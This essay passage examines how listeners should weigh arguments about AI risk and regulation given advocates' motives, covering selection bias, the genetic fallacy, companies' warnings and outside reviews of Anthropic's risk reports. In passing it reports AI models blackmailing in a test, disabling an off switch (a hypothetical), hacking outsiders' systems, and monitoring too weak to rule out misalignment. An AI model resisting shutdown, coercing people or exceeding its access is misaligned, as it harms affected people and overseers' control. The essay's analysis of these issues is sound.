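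All of this applies to people who are new to a subject. Someone who has followed the dispute over data centres for years already knows about all ten towns, so he learns nothing about the other seven from the campaigner's choice of three. He should weigh all ten. He is also the person most likely to be annoyed by her and call her a propagandist. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss any evidence one dislikes, and *The Bottom Line* points out that "My opponent is a clever arguer" is itself a clever argument for someone who has already decided what to believe.

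A newcomer can learn more by checking some evidence he picks himself than by only adjusting for how the advocate picked hers. Suppose the campaigner went looking for three favourable towns, which leaves his estimate at 54%, and he then picks one of the other seven at random and looks up its bills. His estimate should rise to 71% if that town is favourable and fall to 46% if it isn't. Either result changes his estimate more than her three towns did.

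## Does a speaker's motive matter once the argument can be checked?

A speaker's motive has no bearing on an argument that the listener has checked completely. But few listeners can check every step of an argument about AI risk or AI regulation, and the motive can reasonably affect how far they trust the steps they haven't checked.

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives an example close to message testing. A politician adopts a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents wouldn't elect her otherwise. Concluding from this that the position is wrong would be a fallacy. If the position had cost her donations instead, we might admire her courage, but concluding that she was right would be just as fallacious.

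C. S. Lewis called a version of this mistake "Bulverism", after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. A Bulverist assumes that his opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining how the opponent became so silly. Lewis imagined a man who calculates that he has plenty of money in the bank. Studying the man's psychology won't show whether this is wishful thinking. In a passage quoted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis says that the only way to find out is to "work through the sum yourself", and that the psychological causes of an error are worth discussing only after somebody has found the error. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes another line from the essay, which says that Bulverists try to show that their opponents have causes for their beliefs while they themselves have reasons.

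People on both sides of the AI debate respond to arguments by pointing to motives. One person says that safety groups warn about extinction because worried donors pay them to, and another says that investors oppose state laws because the laws would cost them money. Both could be right about the motives, but neither has addressed whether AI is dangerous or the laws are bad.

A source can also count in a claim's favour more easily than against it. Klement points out that a belief from a reliable process is probably true, but a belief from an unreliable one is not therefore probably false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is still right half the time. A source counts against a claim only if it is wrong more often than right. So a paid advocate's motive can make her word worthless as evidence, but it can't normally turn it into evidence for the other side.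 The campaigner's three towns counted against her claim about data centres because she left out the other seven, not because she wanted to persuade anyone.

### How an argument screens off its author

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) uses probability to explain the case for ignoring the speaker. One fact screens off another if, once we know the first, learning the second shouldn't change how likely we think the claim is. Suppose a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time when it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night shouldn't change that figure.

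Expert opinion can work the same way. A true claim tends to have evidence for it, and that evidence convinces experts. Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a 14-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. On their word alone, a listener might be 90% sure of the geologist's claim and 10% sure of the boy's. But if both then make equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist's fame adds very little.

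A speaker's motive matters much less once the listener can check her claim. Suppose a listener starts from even odds that an AI model disabled its own off switch during a test, and then someone tells him that it did. A disinterested engineer has a 90% chance of saying this if it happened and a 10% chance if it didn't, perhaps because she misread the results. The likelihood ratio is 9, so he should be 90% sure. A campaigner who is keen to believe the story has a 90% chance of repeating it if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. That ratio is only 1.5, so he should be 60% sure. If he then reads the full record of the test and sees the model disable the switch, he should be almost certain that it happened, whichever of them told him.

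A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog that first published the essay, objected that he could rearrange Yudkowsky's words into an equally plausible argument that authority screens off evidence. Sometimes it does, because when an expert has seen everything the listener has seen and much more, the listener's own quick look adds little to the expert's verdict. Which screens off the other depends on who has checked more of the evidence. Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Spectators can't examine all the positions it has searched, so they trust its move because they know how the program works. Most people who hear an argument about AI are in much the same position, except that they know less about how the speaker reached the conclusion.

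### What can't the listener check?

Yudkowsky set limits on his own rule. The listener has to be able to follow the technical case, because otherwise it is just "impressive noises". A good authority is also more likely to know of any evidence against a claim, which a listener can't find by checking only the evidence presented. In a comment under the essay, he said that because global warming involves so many observations, people who try to check the evidence themselves will do worse than people who decide whom to trust. A more recent commenter added that listeners often think they have followed an argument when they haven't. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and a partial check may miss it.

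Arguments about AI risk usually combine steps that anyone can check with estimates that almost nobody can. For example, someone might argue that an AI system with a goal will resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal if it is off. A careful reader can examine that reasoning without knowing who wrote it. But whether companies will build systems that pursue goals in this way, and whether training would prevent the problem, are matters of judgement.

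Differences in such estimates compound when the estimates are multiplied. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to happen, and each estimate assumes the earlier ones have happened. A safety campaigner puts them at 80%, 50% and 50%, which gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. An industry spokesman puts them at 40%, 20% and 20%, which gives 1.6%. Neither has chosen an absurd number, and both have multiplied correctly, but one result is more than twelve times the other. Checking the multiplication doesn't tell a listener whether any of the six estimates is right, and it would be naive to ignore that both speakers had an answer they preferred.

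*Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments* (Bondy, 2016) argues that people generally tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying, so their word is some evidence for the premises of their arguments. A vested interest weakens that evidence, and a listener who knows nothing else about the premises may reasonably remain sceptical. Bondy doubts that an interest could ever count against the step from premises to conclusion, which the listener can examine for himself. So if an opponent of a bill argues that high compliance costs would drive start-ups away, her motive is relevant to her unsourced figure for the costs but not to her logic.

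Omissions are harder to check. Nothing in the film that Weiss-Blatt criticised would have led a viewer to suspect that it took hundreds of prompts to produce the Anthropic model's blackmail. But a viewer who thought the director wanted to alarm people would have had some reason to check how the blackmail came about.

How much a speaker's motive matters depends on how good the independent evidence is. The philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and that the tobacco industry later used this against bans elsewhere. The origin is irrelevant because overwhelming evidence shows that smoking is harmful. He contrasts this with Ouija boards. People at a séance feel a glass spell out messages without anyone pushing it, but their own tiny, unconscious muscle movements can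 explain this. That explanation doesn't strictly disprove that ghosts exist, but it removes the participants' only reason for believing that a ghost moved the glass.

The claim that AI could cause human extinction falls between these two cases. Nobody can study past extinctions caused by AI the way doctors have studied lung cancer. But the claim is backed by published arguments and some relevant incidents, and explaining why people find it attractive doesn't address them. The prediction that regulation would make America lose its lead over China is similar, since it also concerns a future nobody has observed.

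### When is a charge of bias fair?

Textbooks call it a circumstantial *ad hominem* when someone attributes an opponent's position to self-interest or dogma. According to Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, introductions to logic typically treat this as an irrelevant attack on the person. The philosopher Douglas Walton thought it was sometimes a legitimate criticism. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) discuss a woman called Wilma, who argues that reports of acid rain exaggerate the problem and that fixing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. If she hadn't disclosed this, Krabbe and Walton think Bob has made a valuable contribution, because the others now have a reason not to take her argument at face value. But people easily mistake such a point for a refutation.

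On their account, a fair charge of bias shifts the burden of proof onto the speaker, but she can still meet it. Wilma could concede that her view is what anyone would expect from a coal company director, then show that an independent agency has reached the same conclusion. The AI Policy Institute did something similar when its director co-wrote a poll question on SB 1047 with a critic of the bill. After that, the poll's funding was no longer enough reason to dismiss the result.

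A charge of bias becomes unfair when the speaker has no possible way to answer it. Krabbe and Walton call this "poisoning the well", as when a journalist says that a politician can never judge an issue objectively because he belongs to his party. They also describe critics who can attack a speaker whatever she says. In their example, Wilma is accused of protecting her company if she says acid rain is a minor problem, and of hypocrisy for working there if she says it is serious. Similarly, a researcher paid by donors worried about extinction could be accused of protecting his job if he says the risk is high, and asked why he took the money if he says it is low. Since he can be attacked for either answer, the attacks don't help a listener judge which answer is right.

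The setting matters too. Krabbe and Walton allow questions about a witness's reliability in court and a candidate's integrity in an election, where people have to rely on someone's word. The less hard evidence there is, the more reasonable such questions become. They also distinguish doubting a speaker from rejecting the claim. A child whose mother smokes may question her sincerity when she tells him not to, but he would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless.

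By this standard, Weiss-Blatt made a fair point when she reported that safety groups were testing which narratives worked best. Her report gave readers a reason to ask for evidence that didn't depend on the wording. It would be unfair to conclude from the testing that the groups' fears were groundless, or to decide that a single federal law must be a bad idea because AI investors fund Leading the Future.

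A listener can also find bias in the wording itself, without knowing anything about the speaker. Walton (2005) warned in *Detecting Bias* that loaded terms can make an argument look like a simple statement of fact. Leading the Future's phrase "chaotic patchwork of state rules" assumes that the rules conflict and that the conflict does harm. Public First Action's term "Big Tech" makes the group's opponents sound powerful before the group has said what they did. "Different states have different AI laws" is duller than Leading the Future's phrase, but it leaves room for a reader to ask how different the laws are.

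Bondy describes an argument by the philosopher Audrey Yap that a prejudice can lower a speaker's credibility even with listeners who know it is only a prejudice. If Yap is right, someone who hears a researcher called a doomsday cultist or an industry shill may trust her less, even if he thinks the insult is stupid.

### Did the arguments come before the tests?

Message testing can't explain why people first made the main arguments for AI risk, because they made them long before such testing began. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Steve Omohundro,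 an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Yudkowsky published a long chapter on AI as a global risk the same year, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought many of these ideas together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Existential Risk Observatory's message tests, which were among the first on the subject, date from December 2022.

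Warnings about extinction did badly in the largest ranking of messages. This is evidence against the suggestion that somebody invented the fear of extinction because it did well with focus groups, and it makes it more likely that the people who still lead with that warning believe it.

However, an old argument can still be wrong. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast take-off, meaning a rapid jump from modest AI to vastly superhuman AI. Supporters hadn't yet dealt with many possible arguments for a slower process, and a number of people changed their minds when other writers later published some of those arguments. Older arguments have also gone through their own selection, because editors publish what they think people will read and readers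 pass on what grips them. The arguments that survive for fifty years may therefore be unusually gripping as well as unusually good.

The main arguments against regulation also predate any message testing about AI, so they did not originate in the AI industry's publicity. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In 1988 the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies often become safer by trying things and correcting mistakes than by trying to prevent every danger in advance. Worry about states passing conflicting rules is much older, and was one reason the US constitution gave Congress power over trade between the states.

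Testing and advertising affect which of these arguments the public hears. Build American AI asked people to help "beat China", which is easier to convey in a few seconds than Wildavsky's case for trial and error. Stigler warned about industries that get the laws they want, so his argument would also be awkward for a group that is backed by AI investors and is asking for a new federal law. On the other side, people hear more about chatbots and children than about Omohundro's reasoning.

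Both sides have also added newer claims, which can't be defended on the basis of age. The script's claim that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and the advertisement's claim that data centres pay their own energy costs both come from recent campaigns, so a reader has to check them directly.

### When the stated reason isn't the real one

People can also make an argument that is true but played no part in convincing them. Robin, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, wrote that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. This matters because a knowledgeable person's conviction is itself evidence. Klement gives the example of being sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens without remembering how he learnt it. If the best explanation for his belief is that he picked it up from a reliable source, his belief is a reason to think it true.

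That reasoning fails if someone says something mainly because audiences like to hear it. Suppose an AI researcher tells a parent that she supports a new law because chatbots are doing serious harm to children. If she studied the evidence first, she might have a 60% chance of saying this if the harm is serious and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a parent who thought serious harm was 50% likely should now think it 75% likely. But suppose she supports the law because she fears extinction, and would talk to parents about children whatever the evidence showed. She is then equally likely to say it whether or not the harm is serious, so the parent should stay at 50%.

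Suppose a safety advocate fears extinction but campaigns on jobs and children, as the Seismic Foundation's researchers recommend. Any study she cites keeps its value. But a parent who is swayed by her conviction will treat it as evidence about the risk to children, when it comes from her fear of extinction. He also misses what he could have learned from it about extinction, the subject she has thought hardest about.

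Some election committees want a particular AI policy but advertise on immigration or health care. In Oregon, AI industry money paid for messages praising a candidate for standing up to drug companies. Her record on drug prices may be excellent, but the industry's spending on her is very weak evidence of that. It is better evidence that the industry expects her to vote the way it wants on AI, though voters can't use that evidence if they don't know who paid. The same is true of the Texan candidates whom Public First Action's committees supported in advertisements that never mentioned AI.

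Individual writers do this as well. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who helped to write the joint poll question, told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he came to the subject partly to defend open-source AI, because he feared that without it a few AI companies would become far more powerful than everyone else. Publicly, he had written more about innovation and the spread of the technology, because he wanted arguments that would make sense to people at the time. He said those arguments were also true, and there is no reason to doubt that he believed them. But refuting his case about innovation might not have changed his mind, since he was also worried about concentrated power.

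A group's hidden motive can also matter after the listener has checked every claim, because it helps predict what the group will settle for. Suppose a parent joins a campaign for a law that would require both age checks on chatbots and safety tests for the most powerful models. He may have verified everything the campaign says about children. But if its leaders mainly fear extinction, they may give up the age checks in return for stronger tests, and he would have wanted to know that before he joined. Similarly, if a committee supports a candidate for some other reason but runs advertisements about drug prices, voters persuaded by those advertisements can't count on the committee to complain if the candidate later votes the other way on drug prices.

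### Is it misleading to start with the lesser harm?

Advocates who start with harms to jobs or children have a good defence. Those harms are real or at least plausible, and a law that requires testing before release could reduce both everyday and catastrophic harms. Starting from what an audience already cares about is also a normal way to teach. A doctor who wants a teenager to stop smoking might talk about bad breath and the price of cigarettes, and nobody would call this deceitful. But the teenager knows that doctors are worried about cancer, whereas a parent who hears about chatbots may have no idea that the speaker fears extinction.

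A dispute on LessWrong about honesty in public writing began when one participant said he was willing never to mention his belief that advanced AI makes stopping global warming less valuable than people think. He expected many readers to respond by doubting that advanced AI was coming, and he cared more about their being right on that question. Another participant replied that this was a marketing method and would work just as well for convincing people to drink Coke. This second participant distinguished between intending to inform, which means giving readers something they can think with, and intending to persuade, which means trying to control what they conclude.

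The distinction is hard for an outsider to apply, since a speaker with either intention could say the same sentence about chatbots. A third participant had a more practical view, that it is reasonable to leave out a point the audience would misunderstand, but wrong to leave out a real drawback of a policy because the audience would understand it correctly and oppose the policy.

This test seems about right, and it applies to both sides. An advocate with 30 seconds of airtime could fairly leave out extinction if mentioning it would make listeners picture killer robots from a film, but not if it would make them understand that she wants to halt AI development and refuse to sign. An AI-funded committee fails the same test if it keeps quiet about AI because voters would understand its aims and object to them.

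Some advocates, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argue for stating their full fear openly. MIRI says that many people at other organisations privately agree with it but soften the message in public. It thinks that audiences can tell when they are being manipulated, and that only the full message will justify the drastic measures it wants. The second reason is the more convincing, because fear of losing a job might lead someone to support retraining or a tax on automation, but it is hardly a reason for an international halt to AI development.

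If MIRI is right about its colleagues, the public also underestimates how many people in the field fear extinction. But MIRI benefits from saying so, and outsiders can't count how many people express that fear in private. Its belief that candour works is also largely untested, since ControlAI's briefings for legislators had no comparison group that heard a milder case.

Even a blunt message leaves things out. In another LessWrong discussion, a participant suspected that groups like MIRI concentrate on halting AI because the public finds that easier to follow than the question of whose values a superintelligent system should serve. He thought the original reasons for avoiding that question were good, but that outsiders who notice the omission assume something sinister. No campaign can explain everything it believes, and MIRI may think the question can wait.

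Advocates can often be candid without giving up the message that works. On the Effective Altruism Forum, critics of Ball's approach pointed out that he could have said what really moved him and then added the other arguments he accepted. A campaign about jobs could do the same in one sentence on its website. The campaign would probably lose some supporters, mostly people who would have left anyway once they learned its real motive.

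## How should AI companies' warnings and reassurances be weighed?

A company's statement about the danger of its own product is much stronger evidence when making it harms the company than when making it helps. With AI companies it is hard to tell whether a statement harms or helps them, since the same warning can impress investors and frighten voters.

Suppose one company gains customers by warning that its new model is dangerous. It warns 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 60% of the time if it isn't. A second company loses customers when it warns, so it warns 40% of the time if its model is dangerous and 5% of the time if it isn't. A warning from the first company has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a warning from the second has a ratio of 8. The table shows how sure a listener who started from even odds should be that the model is dangerous.

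| | The company warns | The company gives no warning |
|---|---|---|
| It gains by warning | 60% | 20% |
| It loses by warning | 89% | 39% |

A company that profits from fear is therefore less believable when it warns and more believable when it doesn't. If a listener thinks the company is equally likely to be of either kind, a warning should make him 67% sure of the danger. It should also make him 77% sure that the company profits from fear, because such companies warn much more often. So he can suspect that the warning is a sales pitch and still take the danger more seriously than he did before hearing it.

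### Do warnings sell AI or damage it?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for decades, and gave access only to selected partners. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing". He compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). He conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate, but thought fear was probably the most effective way for a company to justify keeping control of AI for itself.

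Six months earlier, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", had accused Anthropic of a different motive. He said it was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it used fear to get rules that would help it, and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

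The campaign group AlgorithmWatch suspects the industry of wanting fewer rules. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that companies talk about future catastrophe so that governments will neglect present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium in March 2023 but none of them stopped work. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act. The president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning that September, and some months later pushed to weaken much of the Act. The order of events fits his theory, but she may have had other reasons, such as worry about European competitiveness. The Act also ended up with extra duties for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which would be unexpected if the strategy had succeeded.

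The rival account is that warnings hurt the companies that give them. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* cites a Pew finding that half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and reports that 48 data centre projects worth over $150 billion were blocked or delayed in 2025. Neither figure measures how much of the hostility comes from executives' warnings, and people also object to data centres because of electricity bills and water use.

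The regulatory consequences are clearer. The Mythos announcement prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic later had to suspend two other models for several weeks to comply with export controls. If the announcement was marketing, it had serious drawbacks for Anthropic, though the company may not have foreseen them.

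There is less sign that gloomy warnings hurt sales. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* put Anthropic's annualised revenue in April at $30 billion, compared with the $25 billion OpenAI had last reported. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said that Anthropic's accounting inflated its figure by $8 billion. Even if she was right, the company with the gloomiest message was selling nearly as much as its main rival. Warnings could also either hurt or help recruitment, because a reputation for caution may attract the researchers who worry most.

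### What would tell the two accounts apart?

A listener can't observe a company's motive directly, but the two accounts predict different behaviour.

| Evidence | If the warnings are mainly a sales pitch | If the company believes them |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | They begin once there is a product to sell | They begin earlier |
| Private statements | Calmer than the public ones | Much the same |
| Rules | The company supports only those that suit it | It also accepts rules that restrict it |
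| Former staff | They say the alarm was exaggerated | They repeat it, or say the company played it down |

The timing of the early warnings suggests that they were sincere. Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", nine years before he launched his AI company xAI. Neither man can have invented the fear to weaken a European law that nobody had yet proposed. However, Altman co-founded OpenAI later in 2015 as a laboratory that would develop AI safely, so his warning may have helped a future venture. The early statements also don't prove that either man still believes what he said.

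Few private statements leak, but those that have suggest that executives think about tone as a way of competing. In a memo quoted by Platformer, Dresser told OpenAI's staff that Anthropic's story relied on fear, restriction, and the belief that a few elite people should control AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a caricature. The memo doesn't show whether Dresser thinks AI is dangerous.

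Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has the calmest public message of the main AI leaders. According to Axios (2026), he presents AI as a manageable extension of existing products. But Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind, later signed an appeal for tools to slow AI down. So at least one senior specialist at Google sounds more worried than the chief executive, the opposite of what the marketing account predicts.

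### Which rules do the companies accept?

OpenAI's record on binding rules is hard to reconcile with Altman's warnings. Platformer reports that the company lobbied against SB 1047 in California and for a weaker AI Act in Europe. It also backed an Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which is a reason to check these claims, but most of them are on the public record. Someone who fears extinction could sensibly oppose any one of these laws as badly designed, but after several such cases a listener should begin to doubt that OpenAI wants binding rules.

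Anthropic's record is more mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, compares two lists of its actions. Dario Amodei's list includes support for SB 53 when regulation was politically unpopular, strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, lists actions that count against the company. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. It also drafted a federal bill that would override significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei defended dropping the commitments as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. Mowshowitz agrees that the actions on Amodei's list involved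 sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

These lists contain evidence both for and against Sacks. SB 53 applies to large developers, including Anthropic, so it would be a poor way to hurt start-ups. The draft bill looks more like an attempt to get convenient rules, especially as Amodei has called federal pre-emption of state laws "too blunt". But Sacks was complaining about the state laws, which the bill would have weakened.

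Sacks treats support for regulation as a sign of self-interest, while Kayser-Bril treats resistance to it as one. Anyone who accepts both tests will conclude that every company is self-interested. A more useful test is whether a company accepts disadvantages that its rivals can avoid. By that standard, some of the best evidence comes from changes companies have made to their own research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. This delays products, though outsiders can't easily tell by how much.

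### Warnings from staff, past and present

People who have left a company no longer have to protect its sales. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces a series of warnings from people who left AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, warning of danger to the whole world. These people mostly accused their employers of taking the danger too lightly, which is hard to explain if the companies had been exaggerating it.

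But thousands of people have worked at these companies, and those who leave contentedly rarely write posts about it, so half a dozen alarmed ex-employees may not be representative. Some ex-employees also have new professional interests. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, the company he had criticised. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI the same week, founded the company Safe Superintelligence.

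Statements by current staff can be more revealing. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said publicly that he put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. The statement about control is much harder for a cynic to dismiss as an advertisement for powerful technology than the extinction estimate, because it undermines the reputation for safety that sets Anthropic apart, and Hubinger made it when the company was about to sell shares to the public.

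The largest joint statement by current staff is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building the most advanced models, and Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by early August. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were especially worried that AI systems might design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

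The letter is limited as evidence of what its signatories believe, because they risked little by signing it. It asks no company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so its staff weren't defying their employer. Many signatories will also have discussed the letter with each other, so the 1,324 signatures represent far fewer independent opinions.

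The letter's content is more informative than the number of names. In Altman's theory of fear-based marketing, a company frightens people so that they will trust only that company with AI. The signatories said almost the opposite, that competition is too intense for any company to slow down alone. Rivals trying to sell their own models as uniquely safe would gain little from signing that together. A version of Sacks's theory could still be true, because an international limit on the most advanced models might protect the companies that are already ahead. To test it, a listener would need to know whether the signatories would accept limits that let smaller rivals catch up.

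### When a company says that things are under control

Reassurance about AI generally helps a company with customers, regulators and investors, so it deserves the same suspicion as a warning that helps sales. Dresser also told OpenAI's staff in the memo that "our positive message will win over time". An optimistic message that a company adopts to beat a competitor isn't much evidence that its products are safe. Altman's remarks in July are more useful evidence. He said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI development. In the first remark, he admitted that the company had lost control of its own systems, which it is unlikely to have invented to please customers.

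Anthropic has offered convenient reassurance too. After Claude hacked outsiders' systems, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence that the model had misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back, according to Calvin's list. Readers would have been right to discount the letter because of who sent it.

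Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has publicly backed AI safeguards while funding a group that campaigns against many of them. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, reports that he was one of six executives who signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, promising to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their AI tools from hacking systems in unintended ways. He and his wife had also given $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. Charlie Blaettler of the rival group Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of giving "lip service" to regulation.

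The two positions are logically compatible. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", and Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework. Someone might also prefer voluntary auditing to state laws. But signing a voluntary agreement requires little sacrifice, and $25 million is a lot of money even for a rich man. The donation is therefore better evidence of which rules he would accept, though it is not evidence of whether OpenAI's models are safe.

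Brockman and his wife had promised the super PAC $50 million, but *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that they will not pay the second half after intense criticism. Some of that criticism came from OpenAI staff. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages in which they challenged him over the super PAC. Because heChanged course under so much pressure, his decision is better evidence of what OpenAI's employees want than of what he believes.

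Consultancies that work for AI companies also publish reassuring polls. In May 2026, Milltown Partners, which advises leading AI labs, surveyed 6,872 registered voters about data centres. According to Axios (2026), 38% would support one near their home and 34% would oppose it. Lichtenberg cites two other polls, by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov, in which at least 71% opposed a local data centre. The other 28% in Milltown's poll took neither side. Making them choose would have raised opposition, but to 62% at most, so the timing, wording or sample must also have differed.

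Milltown also found that only 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home, which makes the opposition look like general anger about AI. But that figure needs to be compared with the share of supporters who know of one nearby. If that is also 8%, living near a data centre makes no difference to people's views. The firm's finding that voters supported a moratorium on new data centres by 49% to 16% is probably its most trustworthy, because a consultancy with AI clients had no obvious reason to want that answer.

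### How much does an outside reviewer help?

A company's motive can matter less when a reviewer has seen the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models several times in 2026, and has repeatedly agreed with the conclusion while criticising the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based on evidence beyond Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed from the report alone, which relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

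*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's next report, which ran to 186 pages, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which it hadn't noticed at the time. Both disclosures went against its interest and are easy to believe, but its judgement that the risk was only "low" needed checking.

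METR's staff reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

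A reader who trusted the public report would therefore have overrated Anthropic's monitoring, while one who dismissed it as self-serving would have rejected a conclusion that the reviewers, on balance, shared. Neither could have worked out from Anthropic's motive why the risk was low. The reason matters because safety that depends on a model's limits will disappear as models improve, so this reassurance covers the models of July 2026 and is little evidence about later ones.

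In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Most of the evidence behind that judgement is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

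They also have to trust METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the October review, though it redacted nothing.

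The test for companies also applies to METR. A reviewer who depends on a company for access and has friends there has some reason to be kind, so METR's criticisms of Anthropic deserve more weight than its agreement that the risk is low. The two can't be separated completely, though, because METR's reason for agreeing reflected poorly on Anthropic's safeguards.

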